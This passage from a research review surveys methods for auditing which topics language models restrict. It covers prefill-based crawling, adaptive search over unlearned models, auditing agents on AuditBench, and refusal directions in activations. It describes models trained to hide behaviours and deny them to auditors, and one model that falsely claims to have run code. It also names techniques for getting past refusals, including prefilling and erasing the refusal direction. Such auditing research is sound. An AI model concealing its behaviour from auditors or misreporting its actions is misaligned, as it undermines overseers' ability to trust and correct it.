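The totals give a recall of 0.83 for the crawler and 0.78 for plain asking. The abstract gives 31 topics for the crawler, but 30 fits both the recall in the main text and the six topics listed as missed by both methods. Those six include sharing a dream, expressing curiosity, and limits on style and length. They all concern the kind of request rather than its subject, which would explain why a model asked for forbidden topics leaves them out.

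The crawler found only two topics that plain asking missed: subjective questions, and requests for output in a format that the model can't produce. The methods differed on no other topics, and if they were equally good, the crawler would come out ahead on both of these one time in four. The crawler's wording may also have helped, because most of its roughly twenty openings are about kinds of request, as are both extra topics, while most of the plain questions are about content. Plain asking also needed fewer prompts to reach its total, and an auditor of this model would lose very little by using it instead.

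However, Tulu-3 is probably an easy case. The 19 topics that both methods found in full are mostly ones that might appear in any AI company's policy, so a model could name many of them without any information about its own behaviour. A useful control would be to ask an unrelated model to guess Tulu-3's list. If it also guessed 19 or more of the topics, the benchmark would be weak evidence that models can report their own restrictions.

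### Crawling models with unpublished restrictions

Rager and colleagues then crawled three models whose safety data is not public: Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B. Haiku had no built-in reasoning section to prefill, so they instructed it to reason between a pair of tags before answering and prefilled the start of that reasoning.

All three models refused requests about cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. R1 also refused requests about academic dishonesty, workplace issues and environmental destruction, while the crawls of Llama and Haiku found no refusals on those topics. The models differed much more on political topics. The crawler found that R1 refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and sensitive historical events, and it found no such refusals in the other two models.

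The researchers also asked R1 directly which topics it restricts. Its answers included the same illegal activities that the crawler found, but none of those political subjects. This is the best evidence for the crawler, because an auditor who relied on R1's own description would have concluded that it had only ordinary safety rules.

This evidence is still a single comparison on one model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not report results from plain questions for Llama-3.3-70B or Haiku, and nobody outside DeepSeek has a full list to score either method against. Language could also explain part of the gap between the methods, because the plain questions were all in English, while most of the terms the crawler got from R1 were in Chinese. Asking R1 the same questions in Chinese would be an easy way to check, but the paper reports no such test.

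Another experiment helps separate the effect of prefilling from that of the wording. Using R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, the researchers put the same kind of opening in different places and compared coverage of 17 broad topics. Prefilling the start of the reasoning covered the most, 16, missing only Chinese historical events. Putting the opening at the end of the user's message brought up those events and Chinese territorial disputes, both of which direct prompting missed. So some of the gain doesn't depend on prefilling, which matters for auditors whose interface doesn't allow it. It is also worth trying more than one position, since even the best one missed a topic that another found.

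### Can the model name what it avoids?

The crawler works only if the model can name the topics it avoids, restricted terms lead to one another, and the refusal test removes terms the model made up. There is some evidence on each assumption, and the first looks the weakest.

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their policy on each of 45 categories of harm. The questions covered what the model does by default, when it refuses, when it helps, and whether a fictional or professional setting makes a difference. Mittal then sent the models test prompts in each category and measured how often their behaviour matched the stated policy.

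| Model | Behaviour matched the rule | Refused original harmful prompts | Refused reworded harmful prompts | Policies too vague to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 94% | 75% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 56% | 19% | 0 |

In most of the mismatches, the model's stated policy was to refuse without exception, but it complied. Llama's stated policy was to always refuse in 36 of the 45 categories.

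These scores understate how reliable self-reports are for finding topics. The harmful prompts consisted of 450 originals and 9,000 reworded versions, so the scores mostly reflect how easily rewording gets past a refusal. The original prompts better show whether a model avoids a subject when asked plainly, and even DeepSeek refused about two thirds of them. The judge that sorted the stated policies into types is also a problem. Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 because it was supposedly not one of the four models under test, but it was.

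A model that claims restrictions it doesn't have does little harm to a crawl, because the crawler tests each claim and drops the false ones. Omissions are much worse, since the crawler never tests a subject that the model doesn't name. Mittal's study can't measure omissions because it supplied the categories. However, some of o4-mini's vague policies in the study were replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that", which an auditor can treat as a reason to test the category.

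Rager and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the crawler finds only behaviour that the model can describe. Training a model on example refusals changes how it responds, but the model may not be able to describe the change. It might refuse a subject every time without having learned that the subject is "forbidden".

Conversely, a model can produce a correct list without drawing on any information about itself. R1's training text presumably contains many descriptions of censorship in China, and a prefilled sentence about forbidden topics could prompt the model to repeat them. If the refusal test confirms a term, the auditor has still found a real restriction. But a list built from public knowledge would leave out restrictions that nobody has written about, which are the ones an auditor without a prior list most needs to find.

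### Do restricted terms lead to one another?

Rager and colleagues observed that each term tended to lead to related ones, and they suggest that an auditor could focus a crawl on one area by choosing the seeds. They don't measure how strong these links are. Following links seems to have added little on Tulu-3, because plain asking found 28 of the 30 topics without it. On R1, the crawler differed from plain asking in both its prefills and its use of earlier terms as seeds, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two brought up the political subjects.

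Even if related terms do lead to one another, the crawler can miss a restricted term that is reachable only through an innocent or borderline one, because it continues only from terms that pass the refusal test. In the invented example, the model refused three of six requests critical of the transport ministry, just enough to pass. A topic that the model refuses half the time passes only 66% of tests, so in about a third of crawls the ministry would not have become a seed and the ferry sinking might never have come up. If the only route ran through two such terms, the crawler would get past both 43% of the time.

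An obscure company or person may be restricted even when no related topic is. The crawler could then find the restriction only if the model happened to name that company or person in answer to an unrelated seed. Auditors can reduce both problems by sometimes continuing from rejected terms and by starting separate crawls from varied subjects, such as sport, business and local news. This would use more queries, many of which would find nothing, but the result would depend less on a few early tests.

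### Does the refusal test remove invented terms?

Even a model with no restrictions would continue a prefilled list, so the crawl depends on the refusal test to remove false entries, such as "religion" in the invented example.

Some of the published terms are not topics. R1's list includes "any possible problems", "none", and a complete stock refusal in Chinese, in which the model apologises for not yet having learned to answer the question. It is hard to say what six requests about "any possible problems" would test. Llama's list contains the Chinese word for a trojan, a kind of malicious software, mistranslated as "Horse". An embedding of "horse" won't be close to one of "computer virus", so errors like this let duplicates through.

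A more serious problem is that many of Llama's terms include a refusal. One entry reads "LGBTQ+" followed by a statement that the model can't provide any information or guidance on the topic. If the crawler includes the whole entry when it asks the model to write test requests, the refusal wording could make the model more likely to decline, which the crawler counts as a refusal of the topic. The test would then not be independent of the prefill. The paper mentions some cleaning of the text but not whether it removes these sentences. Anyone who repeats the method should cut each term down to its subject before testing it, and should check surprising entries such as "LGBTQ+" with ordinary questions.

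### Models that resist a prefill

The crawler also depends on the model following text that the auditor has written for it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice inserted text and whether they follow it. They used trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven paraphrases. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation.

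When the researchers asked afterwards whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their location. It never disowned text it had written. With the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference, including in 49% of cases where the insertion was in its reasoning.

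Across all the models, detection of inserted reasoning and resistance to it were almost unrelated (r = 0.08). An auditor therefore can't judge whether a prefilled list is reliable by asking the model if it noticed the prefill. Writing the prefill in the model's own style may not help much either. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it far more often, but the change had little consistent effect on resistance.

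A preference for indie games is not a topic restriction, so the rates for a crawl could be quite different. If a model resists, it will probably abandon the list after a few items or say that it has no such list. The refusal test can't recover the missing terms, because they never reach it. It would help if auditors reported how many prefilled lists the model broke off, since a high share would mean the crawl had probably missed many terms.

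### Where prefilling still works

For some commercial models, getting access to prefilling is now a bigger obstacle than the model's resistance. In 2025, Claude was the main proprietary model that allowed prefilling, though not with extended thinking, its built-in reasoning mode, according to Anthropic's guide from that period. Anthropic has since dropped the feature from newer models, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, does not support it. Claude Fable 5, released in June, returns an error if a request contains a prefill, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return one.

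Several services that host Chinese models still offer it:

- Huawei Cloud (2026) calls it "prefix completion" and uses a DeepSeek model in its example.
- SiliconFlow offers the same feature for the language models it hosts, with GLM-5.1 as the example.
- Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes an equivalent for Qwen.
- LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation for a tool that connects to many providers, gives DeepSeek's chat model as one that supports prefilling.

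Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accept prefills through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. The crawler can therefore still be used on many of the models most likely to have Chinese political restrictions, where simply asking worked worst. It is much less usable on the newest American proprietary models.

No other team appears to have published a repeat of the crawl. Part of it is now harder to repeat because Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own interface in February 2026, though the model was still available on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud at that point. The Llama and DeepSeek crawls are the obvious ones to replicate first because they need only the public weights and enough computing power. Ideally, the replications would use plain questions in Chinese as well as English.

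Without prefilling, an auditor can still put the list's opening at the end of the user's message, as in the R1-1776 experiment. Rager and colleagues also suggest replacing the prefill with other ways of getting past refusals, such as role-play, but leave this to future work. The auditor can apply the same refusal test to topics found by either method, and so loses some candidate topics but doesn't have to lower the standard for counting a topic as restricted.

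Some interfaces now include labels for a few restrictions. Since May 2026, Anthropic has documented a field that gives a category for some refusals, such as "cyber" or "bio". In June it added "reasoning_extraction" for requests that it blocks under its rules against reverse engineering or copying its models' outputs. These labels come from the company's system rather than from the model's description of itself, so they avoid the problems of self-report. But they are so broad that an auditor who sees "bio" still has to find out which biology questions the service refuses. The field can also be empty.

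## Searching a large set of questions under a query budget

If a model doesn't disclose its restrictions, the auditor has to ask about subjects directly and see which ones it avoids. No query budget covers every subject, so the auditor needs a way to choose what to ask next. Researchers studying internet censorship faced the same problem almost two decades ago.

### Choosing words by their meaning

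In 2007, routers in China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, scanned web requests for blacklisted words and sent a reset signal to break the connection when they found one. The blacklist was secret, but anyone abroad could test a word by sending it to a Chinese web server and watching for a reset. *ConceptDoppler* (Crandall, Zinn and colleagues, 2007) used this method to recover part of the list.

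The ConceptDoppler project took its vocabulary of 942,033 terms from the links in Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers waited 5 seconds after a normal reply and 100 seconds after a reset, so testing every term would have taken at least 54 days and put a heavy load on other people's networks. According to the project's FAQ, testing words that will probably never be blocked also delays the discovery of newly blocked ones.

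They chose words with latent semantic analysis, which places terms close together if they appear in similar documents. It starts from a table with a row for each term and a column for each article, and gives less weight to common terms. A matrix factorisation then compresses the table to 600 dimensions. The closeness of two terms a and b is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

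The researchers picked 12 starting concepts, such as the 4 June events, Taiwan and Germany, and tested the 2,500 terms closest to each, plus 2,500 random terms as a control. Each list took 3.5 hours on average, and they found 122 blocked keywords.

The list for the newspaper *The Epoch Times* contained 37 blocked terms, and the list for "Red Terror" contained 32. The list for Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, contained none, while the random list contained four. Across all 12 lists, 0.53% of the terms were blocked, compared with 0.16% of the random ones. Searching by meaning therefore found about three times as many blocked terms per test, but the result depended heavily on the starting concept.

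Only one of the four blocked terms in the random list was also on another list. The other three were the Italian poet Ludovico Ariosto, a Russian name and a road in Tokyo. The filter probably blocked some of these by accident. Crandall and colleagues confirmed one such accident with the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The last two characters of its Chinese name, which sound like "falen", were enough to cause a reset. They suspect the censors were trying to catch alternative spellings of Falun Gong.

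Searching by meaning is a poor way to find restrictions that depend on spelling. Chat services could have such restrictions too, since a filter that matches text against a Chinese lab's keyword library could block unrelated questions that happen to contain a keyword. A restriction that a model learned in training probably depends more on meaning, so this kind of search would be better at finding it.

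### How Targeted Active Search works

Crandall and colleagues fixed their lists before testing began, whereas an adaptive search uses each reply to choose the next question. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* describes the best-documented example for language models, Targeted Active Search. The method is used on "unlearned" models, which a developer has trained to withhold certain facts, such as those about one author, while still answering other questions. The searcher sees only text replies and doesn't know whom the withheld facts are about, but has a large set of questions that the developer did not target.

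The search has five steps:

1. It extracts the names from the known questions to make a pool of candidate entities. It then replaces the names with blanks to make templates, such as "Where was ___ born?"
2. It spends up to 20% of the budget on a warm-up that spreads questions widely over entities and templates.
3. It spends at least 70% on adaptive questions, each chosen using the replies so far.
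4. It spends up to 10% on a confirmation round, which asks the leading candidates the same number of questions from the same templates and ranks them by how often the model refuses.
5. It puts the winning entity into every template, asks those questions, and reports the ones that the model refuses.

The adaptive step keeps a Beta distribution for every entity and every template. A Beta distribution describes an uncertain estimate of a probability. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). Every entity starts at α = β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely. After each reply, the search updates the entities in the question:

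- refusal: α increases by 4w
- answer: β increases by 1

Here w is the entity's share of the credit. If the question contains one entity, w is 1. If it contains two, the search can't tell which one caused the refusal, so it divides the credit in proportion to their current means:

w₁ = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

Templates move in the opposite direction, so a template that the model refuses for everyone soon loses priority.

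The search chooses each question by Thompson sampling. It draws one random number from each distribution and picks the template and entity with the highest draws. It usually picks entities with high means, but it sometimes picks one it has tested only once or twice, because that entity's wide distribution can produce a high draw.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose a model withholds information about a contract between two companies, Alba and Borea. The search begins with no evidence about any company.

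| Question | Reply | Company | Credit share | New α, β | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alba and Borea | refusal | Alba | 0.50 | 3, 1 | 0.75 |
| | | Borea | 0.50 | 3, 1 | 0.75 |
| 2. Alba and Cato | answer | Alba | – | 3, 2 | 0.60 |
| | | Cato | – | 1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 3. Alba and Borea, new template | refusal | Alba | 0.44 | 4.78, 2 | 0.70 |
| | | Borea | 0.56 | 5.22, 1 | 0.84 |

In the third update, Alba's share is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.44, so its α rises by 4 × 0.44 = 1.78. Borea gets the larger share because the model has not yet answered any question about it.

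Because of the factor of 4, one refusal in a search for a single entity raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.83, and it takes four answers to bring it back. The researchers justify this weighting with a likelihood ratio. If the model refuses questions about a hidden entity with probability p₁ and about other entities with probability p₀, a refusal changes the log odds that the entity is hidden by ln(p₁/p₀), and an answer changes them by ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). This formula implies that an answer is strong evidence when p₁ is near 1, although the researchers argue that it is weak. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.05, a refusal adds 2.9 to the log odds and an answer subtracts 2.3.

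A factor of about 4 makes sense if the model refuses only half the questions about the hidden entity. With p₁ = 0.5, a refusal adds 2.3 and an answer subtracts 0.64. This may be the more realistic case, because unlearning usually removes only some facts about an entity. For a topic the model always avoids, an auditor should give answers more weight.

### Results on unlearned models

The researchers tested the method on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, each with three unlearning methods and three datasets. The table gives averages for models with one hidden target. On the PISTOL dataset, the target is an ordered pair of entities, so a relation from A to B differs from one from B to A.

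| | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 71 | 552 pairs | 223 |
| Possible questions | 1,278 | 18,216 | 804,138 |
| Query budget | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Target found: Targeted Active Search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target found: upper confidence bound | 92.6% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Target found: random questions | 85.2% | 29.6% | 18.5% |
| Target found: every possible question | 100% | 88.9% | ran out of memory |
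| Recall of hidden questions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Precision of hidden questions | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The last two rows are for Targeted Active Search. The upper confidence bound method is a standard adaptive search that favours candidates with high refusal scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tested.

The search found the target every time, but the tests used only three targets, one per dataset, hidden in many models. TOFU's target, for example, was the invented author Jaime Vasquez. Other targets could be harder to find. DUSK's target was easy to find, since asking random questions found it 85% of the time.

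Before searching, the method merged 3,606 question templates, many of which ask the same thing in different words, into 74 and kept the 30 with short factual answers. This reduced the number of possible questions from 804,138 to 223 × 30 = 6,690, and a budget of 5,000 queries would cover 75% of the smaller set. Comparing the budget with the original 804,138 therefore makes the search look more efficient than it was.

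The researchers also ran Targeted Active Search on the original TOFU templates. It found the target in 87.5% of cases, so it can work in the larger space, but the upper confidence bound method did equally well. The advantage on TOFU therefore seems to come from merging the templates. On PISTOL and DUSK, where the templates needed no merging, Targeted Active Search still did better than the standard method.

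The precision figures are probably too low for an auditor's purposes, because a reported question that the model did refuse is still scored as wrong if it doesn't match the unlearning training data. Some of these refusals will be real restrictions that generalised beyond that data, and an auditor would want to report them. The recall figures, however, depend on a lenient judge, which accepted "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" as a match for a question about whether his birth details are documented.

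The search could find restricted topics even when the answers were well hidden. With one of the unlearning methods, the models' replies on PISTOL shared no words with the withheld answers, but the search still reconstructed 96% of the hidden questions.

### Why asking everything can give the wrong answer

On PISTOL, even asking every possible question ranked the wrong pair first in 11% of runs, because unlearning had spread to related questions. A model trained to withhold the relation between A and B often also refused questions about A and C, or about A and B in reverse order. Several pairs then had similar refusal rates, so a small amount of noise could put the wrong one first.

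Targeted Active Search pools the evidence on each entity across all the pairs that contain it. If the model refuses nearly every question about A, the search first selects A and then runs a confirmation round that compares A's possible partners on the same templates. Without this round, accuracy on PISTOL never rose above 75% at any budget, because the adaptive step gives some candidates thirty questions and others two, so their averages aren't comparable.

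The same problem would affect an audit of a chat model. If the model avoids discussing one dissident and sometimes refuses questions about that person's relatives, a simple ranking by refusals could put a relative first. Even an auditor whose query budget covers every question should compare the leading candidates, using an equal set of new questions for each.

### Two hidden entities

The researchers also hid two entities at once in DUSK and TOFU models, using two different pairs for each dataset. The search always ranked both hidden entities above all the others. It then used the largest drop in refusal rate between neighbours on the ranked list to determine how many entities to report.

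| Hidden pair | Reported one | Reported two | Reported three | Entity recall | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK, pair A | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DUSK, pair B | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| TOFU, pair A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| TOFU, pair B | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The search reported the wrong number in 10 of the 36 runs. A chat model may have dozens of restrictions with refusal rates from 50% to 100%, so there may be no clear drop. An auditor would do better to test each candidate against a fixed threshold than to look for a drop.

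### A list of everything

The main limitation of Targeted Active Search is that it can find only hidden entities that are already in the candidate pool. This is always true in the unlearning datasets, where every hidden entity also appears in the questions that the searcher starts with. An outside auditor of a commercial chat model has no such set of questions, and would have to build a pool broad enough to include subjects that nobody suspects, for instance from encyclopedia titles and news archives.

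That is still an improvement, since a list of everything requires no guess about what the developer wants to hide. But it takes many queries. The TOFU runs used about 22 per candidate, and at that rate the 942,033 terms in Crandall and colleagues' vocabulary would need about 21 million. This is partly because a refusal on one name gives Targeted Active Search no information about a related name unless both appear in the same question. Combining it with a map of which terms are related in meaning, so that a refusal about one strike leader raises the priority of others, could considerably reduce the number of queries.

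The refusal test would also need to change. Developers often train unlearned models to reply "I don't know", so the method counts that answer as a refusal. An ordinary chat model will truthfully give that answer about thousands of obscure people in a broad pool, and the search would use much of its query budget on them. The test would also miss most deflections.

### Agents that choose their own questions

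An auditing agent is a language model instructed to investigate another model. It does not need a fixed pool of questions, because it can invent subjects, read the replies and follow up on anything odd. If the target gives a strangely vague reply about a ferry company, the agent can ask follow-up questions that no list of templates would contain, first about accidents and then about particular years.

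The largest public test of such agents is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour to some models with 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and to others with 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour.

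Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the model only on conversations with the confessions removed. A stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two ways of teaching the behaviour with the two ways of suppressing confessions gave four versions for each of the 14 behaviours.

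The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before giving ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. This scoring is a weak measure of precision, since a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
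| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user-message sampling, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| User-message sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user-message sampling, it writes what a user might say. Neither tool helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The tools helped when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent read all the replies. Asking many varied questions seems to have mattered more than making any single question clever, which is encouraging for topic searches, where the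 main problem is coverage.

User-message sampling, in which the target model writes the user's messages, may be especially useful for finding restricted topics. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, but with user-message sampling the target produced messages from users who said they worked there. The agent followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained with example conversations. A model trained to refuse questions about a ferry disaster might likewise produce user messages that ask about the ferry. The method requires control over the raw chat format, which anyone with the weights has but hosted services seldom allow.

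Some tools made the agent perform worse. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as with ordinary chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an agent with a better steering tool succeeded 83% to 91% of the time on the models that learned from documents, compared with 42% to 44% for an agent without steering.

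### What training against confession did

Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, KTO. Because the groups also learned from different material, the stronger training doesn't account for the whole drop. On document-trained models, the success rate with batched text completion fell only from 86.6% to 82.6% when KTO replaced the weaker method. On conversation-trained models, most of the benefit of the batched tools disappeared under KTO, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

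The hardest group is probably the most relevant to commercial models, which also learn from example answers and from comparisons between better and worse ones. These results suggest that current agents would often miss a model's restrictions if its developer had also trained it not to reveal them. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might do considerably better.

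The agent's failures may also partly reflect the models it investigated, since an agent can't find a behaviour that hardly ever appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B, and kept only seven after filtering by how clearly each model showed its behaviour. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did check that each of their Llama models showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

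### How close is this to finding restricted topics?

Only one of the 14 behaviours involves withholding information. The "Animal Welfare" models show strong concern for animals and withhold information that users might use to harm animals. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. Narrower restrictions may be harder to find, because many everyday questions about pests, farming or fishing could trigger this behaviour, while a restriction on one local scandal would come up much less often.

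A better comparison may be the models that criticise AI regulation only when the user mentions specific legislation. Like a narrow topic restriction, this behaviour doesn't appear until someone raises the subject. On one version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with batched prefilling or text completion. That version came from the easiest group, so 15 of 16 is probably close to the best case.

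AuditBench also hides one behaviour in each model, and the agent needs to name it only once, whereas a topic audit has to find every restricted topic. An agent that reports one restriction and stops would succeed by AuditBench's standard, but its recall would be 2.5% on a model with 40 restricted topics.

Real censored models would make a more realistic test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses two Qwen models, with up to 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive Chinese topics. Prefilling and sampling without the chat format were among the best ways to get the withheld facts, and the strongest techniques also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek R1. Text completion and prefilling were also useful in AuditBench. But the researchers chose the topics in advance and measured how many facts they recovered. The obvious next experiment is to give an agent the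 same models without the list of topics and count how many of the 12 it finds.

### Rewarding new discoveries

Another approach is to train or evolve a program that writes questions, rewarding it when the target reacts in the desired way. Security researchers use such programs for red teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. The risk for discovery is that a program rewarded for every refusal can find one forbidden subject and keep generating different questions about it.

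A simple remedy is to pay less for questions that resemble earlier successes. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and s is the question's highest similarity to any question that the model has already refused, the reward could be

reward = r × (1 − s)

A refused question with a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one then earns 0.1, while one with a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.8.

Several red-team generators use related ideas. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one that adds a novelty objective and another that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. It also describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses quality-diversity search. This method groups prompts by features such as subject and style and keeps the best prompt in each group, so the results aren't mostly variations of one success. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities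 in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same approach to safety failures. A topic audit could group questions by country, decade and type of event.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning made a Qwen3-8B model better at attacks, but the untrained version's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and diversity, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Evolving the prompts avoids that risk because the program that writes them doesn't change.

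Refusal discovery needs a generator that seeks out refusals, whereas most red-team generators try to get past them. *ORFuzz* (Zhang and Wang, 2025) evolves harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses. On average, 6.98% of its generated questions were confirmed to be wrongly refused, more than twice the rate of earlier methods. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) evolves instructions to make a refusal as likely as possible.

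Both look for harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Zhang and Wang choose their starting questions by safety category. Ten models refused their 1,855 questions 63.56% of the time on average. Such questions are useful for measuring general caution, but a question that most models refuse is weak evidence of a restriction specific to one model. A generator for topic audits should start from ordinary subjects and get no reward for a question that other models also refuse.

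*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The search may have missed prompts that would elicit those two behaviours.

Kane and colleagues checked the search's results by training the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable parameters. A model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. With 5% of the parameters, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero, which supports the search's negative results for those two. An auditor could use similar training to check a suspected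 restriction, but would first need examples of the behaviour, and the result would not reveal which questions trigger it.

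## Reading restrictions from the model's internal activations

All of these searches rely on the model's written replies to judge a subject. An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine the activations it computes before it writes anything. Computing these for one question takes much less time than generating an answer, so the auditor can check many more subjects with the same computing power.

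### From activations to a direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers who study refusal usually take the activation at the last token before the answer, because the answer's opening words depend on it.

To find a refusal direction, they run the model on some prompts that it refuses and some that it answers, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

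r = mean(h over refused prompts) − mean(h over answered prompts)

Here h is a prompt's activation, and r is an arrow from the centre of the answered group to the centre of the refused group. Projecting a new prompt x onto that arrow gives it a score:

score(x) = h(x) · r / |r|

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three refused prompts have the activations (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), and three answered prompts have (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so r is (3, 4), which has length 5.

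| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average answered prompt | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Average refused prompt | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| New prompt A | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| New prompt B | (6, −1) | 2.8 |

Prompt A scores closer to the refused group. Prompt B is far from both groups, but it gets the same score as an average answered prompt because the step from (2, 2) to (6, −1) is at right angles to r. If the model refuses B for a reason unrelated to the first three refusals, the score doesn't reflect that.

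Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this method for refusal in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared harmful with harmless instructions, using 128 of each to compute candidate directions and 32 of each to choose the best one. They found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests that it normally refused, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. These effects show that the direction causes refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

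In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans later fitted a direction using prompts sorted by how often the model actually refused them, so their method doesn't assume that refusals are about harm. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found up to five refusal directions at right angles to one another in every model tested, and any positive mixture of them also produced refusals. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal and found that some prompts can suppress a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A direction fitted on harmful requests may therefore measure harm, refusal or both.

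### How the fear lexicon works

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used a direction of this kind to score 71,583 English words by how far each one pushes a model towards refusal. They call the resulting table a "fear" lexicon. This is the closest any white-box method has come to listing a model's restrictions without a prior list, because nobody has to guess which words will score highly.

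They developed the method on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, in four steps:

1. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended every word to every prompt and recorded the activations just before the answer.
2. For each of the 2,304 combinations of a prompt and a pair, they subtracted the neutral activation from the harm activation. This cancels the effect of the prompt itself and of adding any word at all.
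3. They averaged these differences to get one shared shift, which became the direction.
4. They appended each of the 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, and measured how far the word moved the activation along the direction. A word's score is its average over the 48 prompts.

The third step works because every prompt meets every pair. The difference D for prompt p and word pair w splits into four parts:

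D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

μ is the shared shift, A is what the prompt adds, B is what the word pair adds, and I is the remainder. For example, suppose each shift is a single number, and two word pairs shift the first prompt by 6 and 4 and the second prompt by 2 and 0. The shared shift is the average, 3. The prompts add +2 and −2, the word pairs add +1 and −1, and the remainder is 0.

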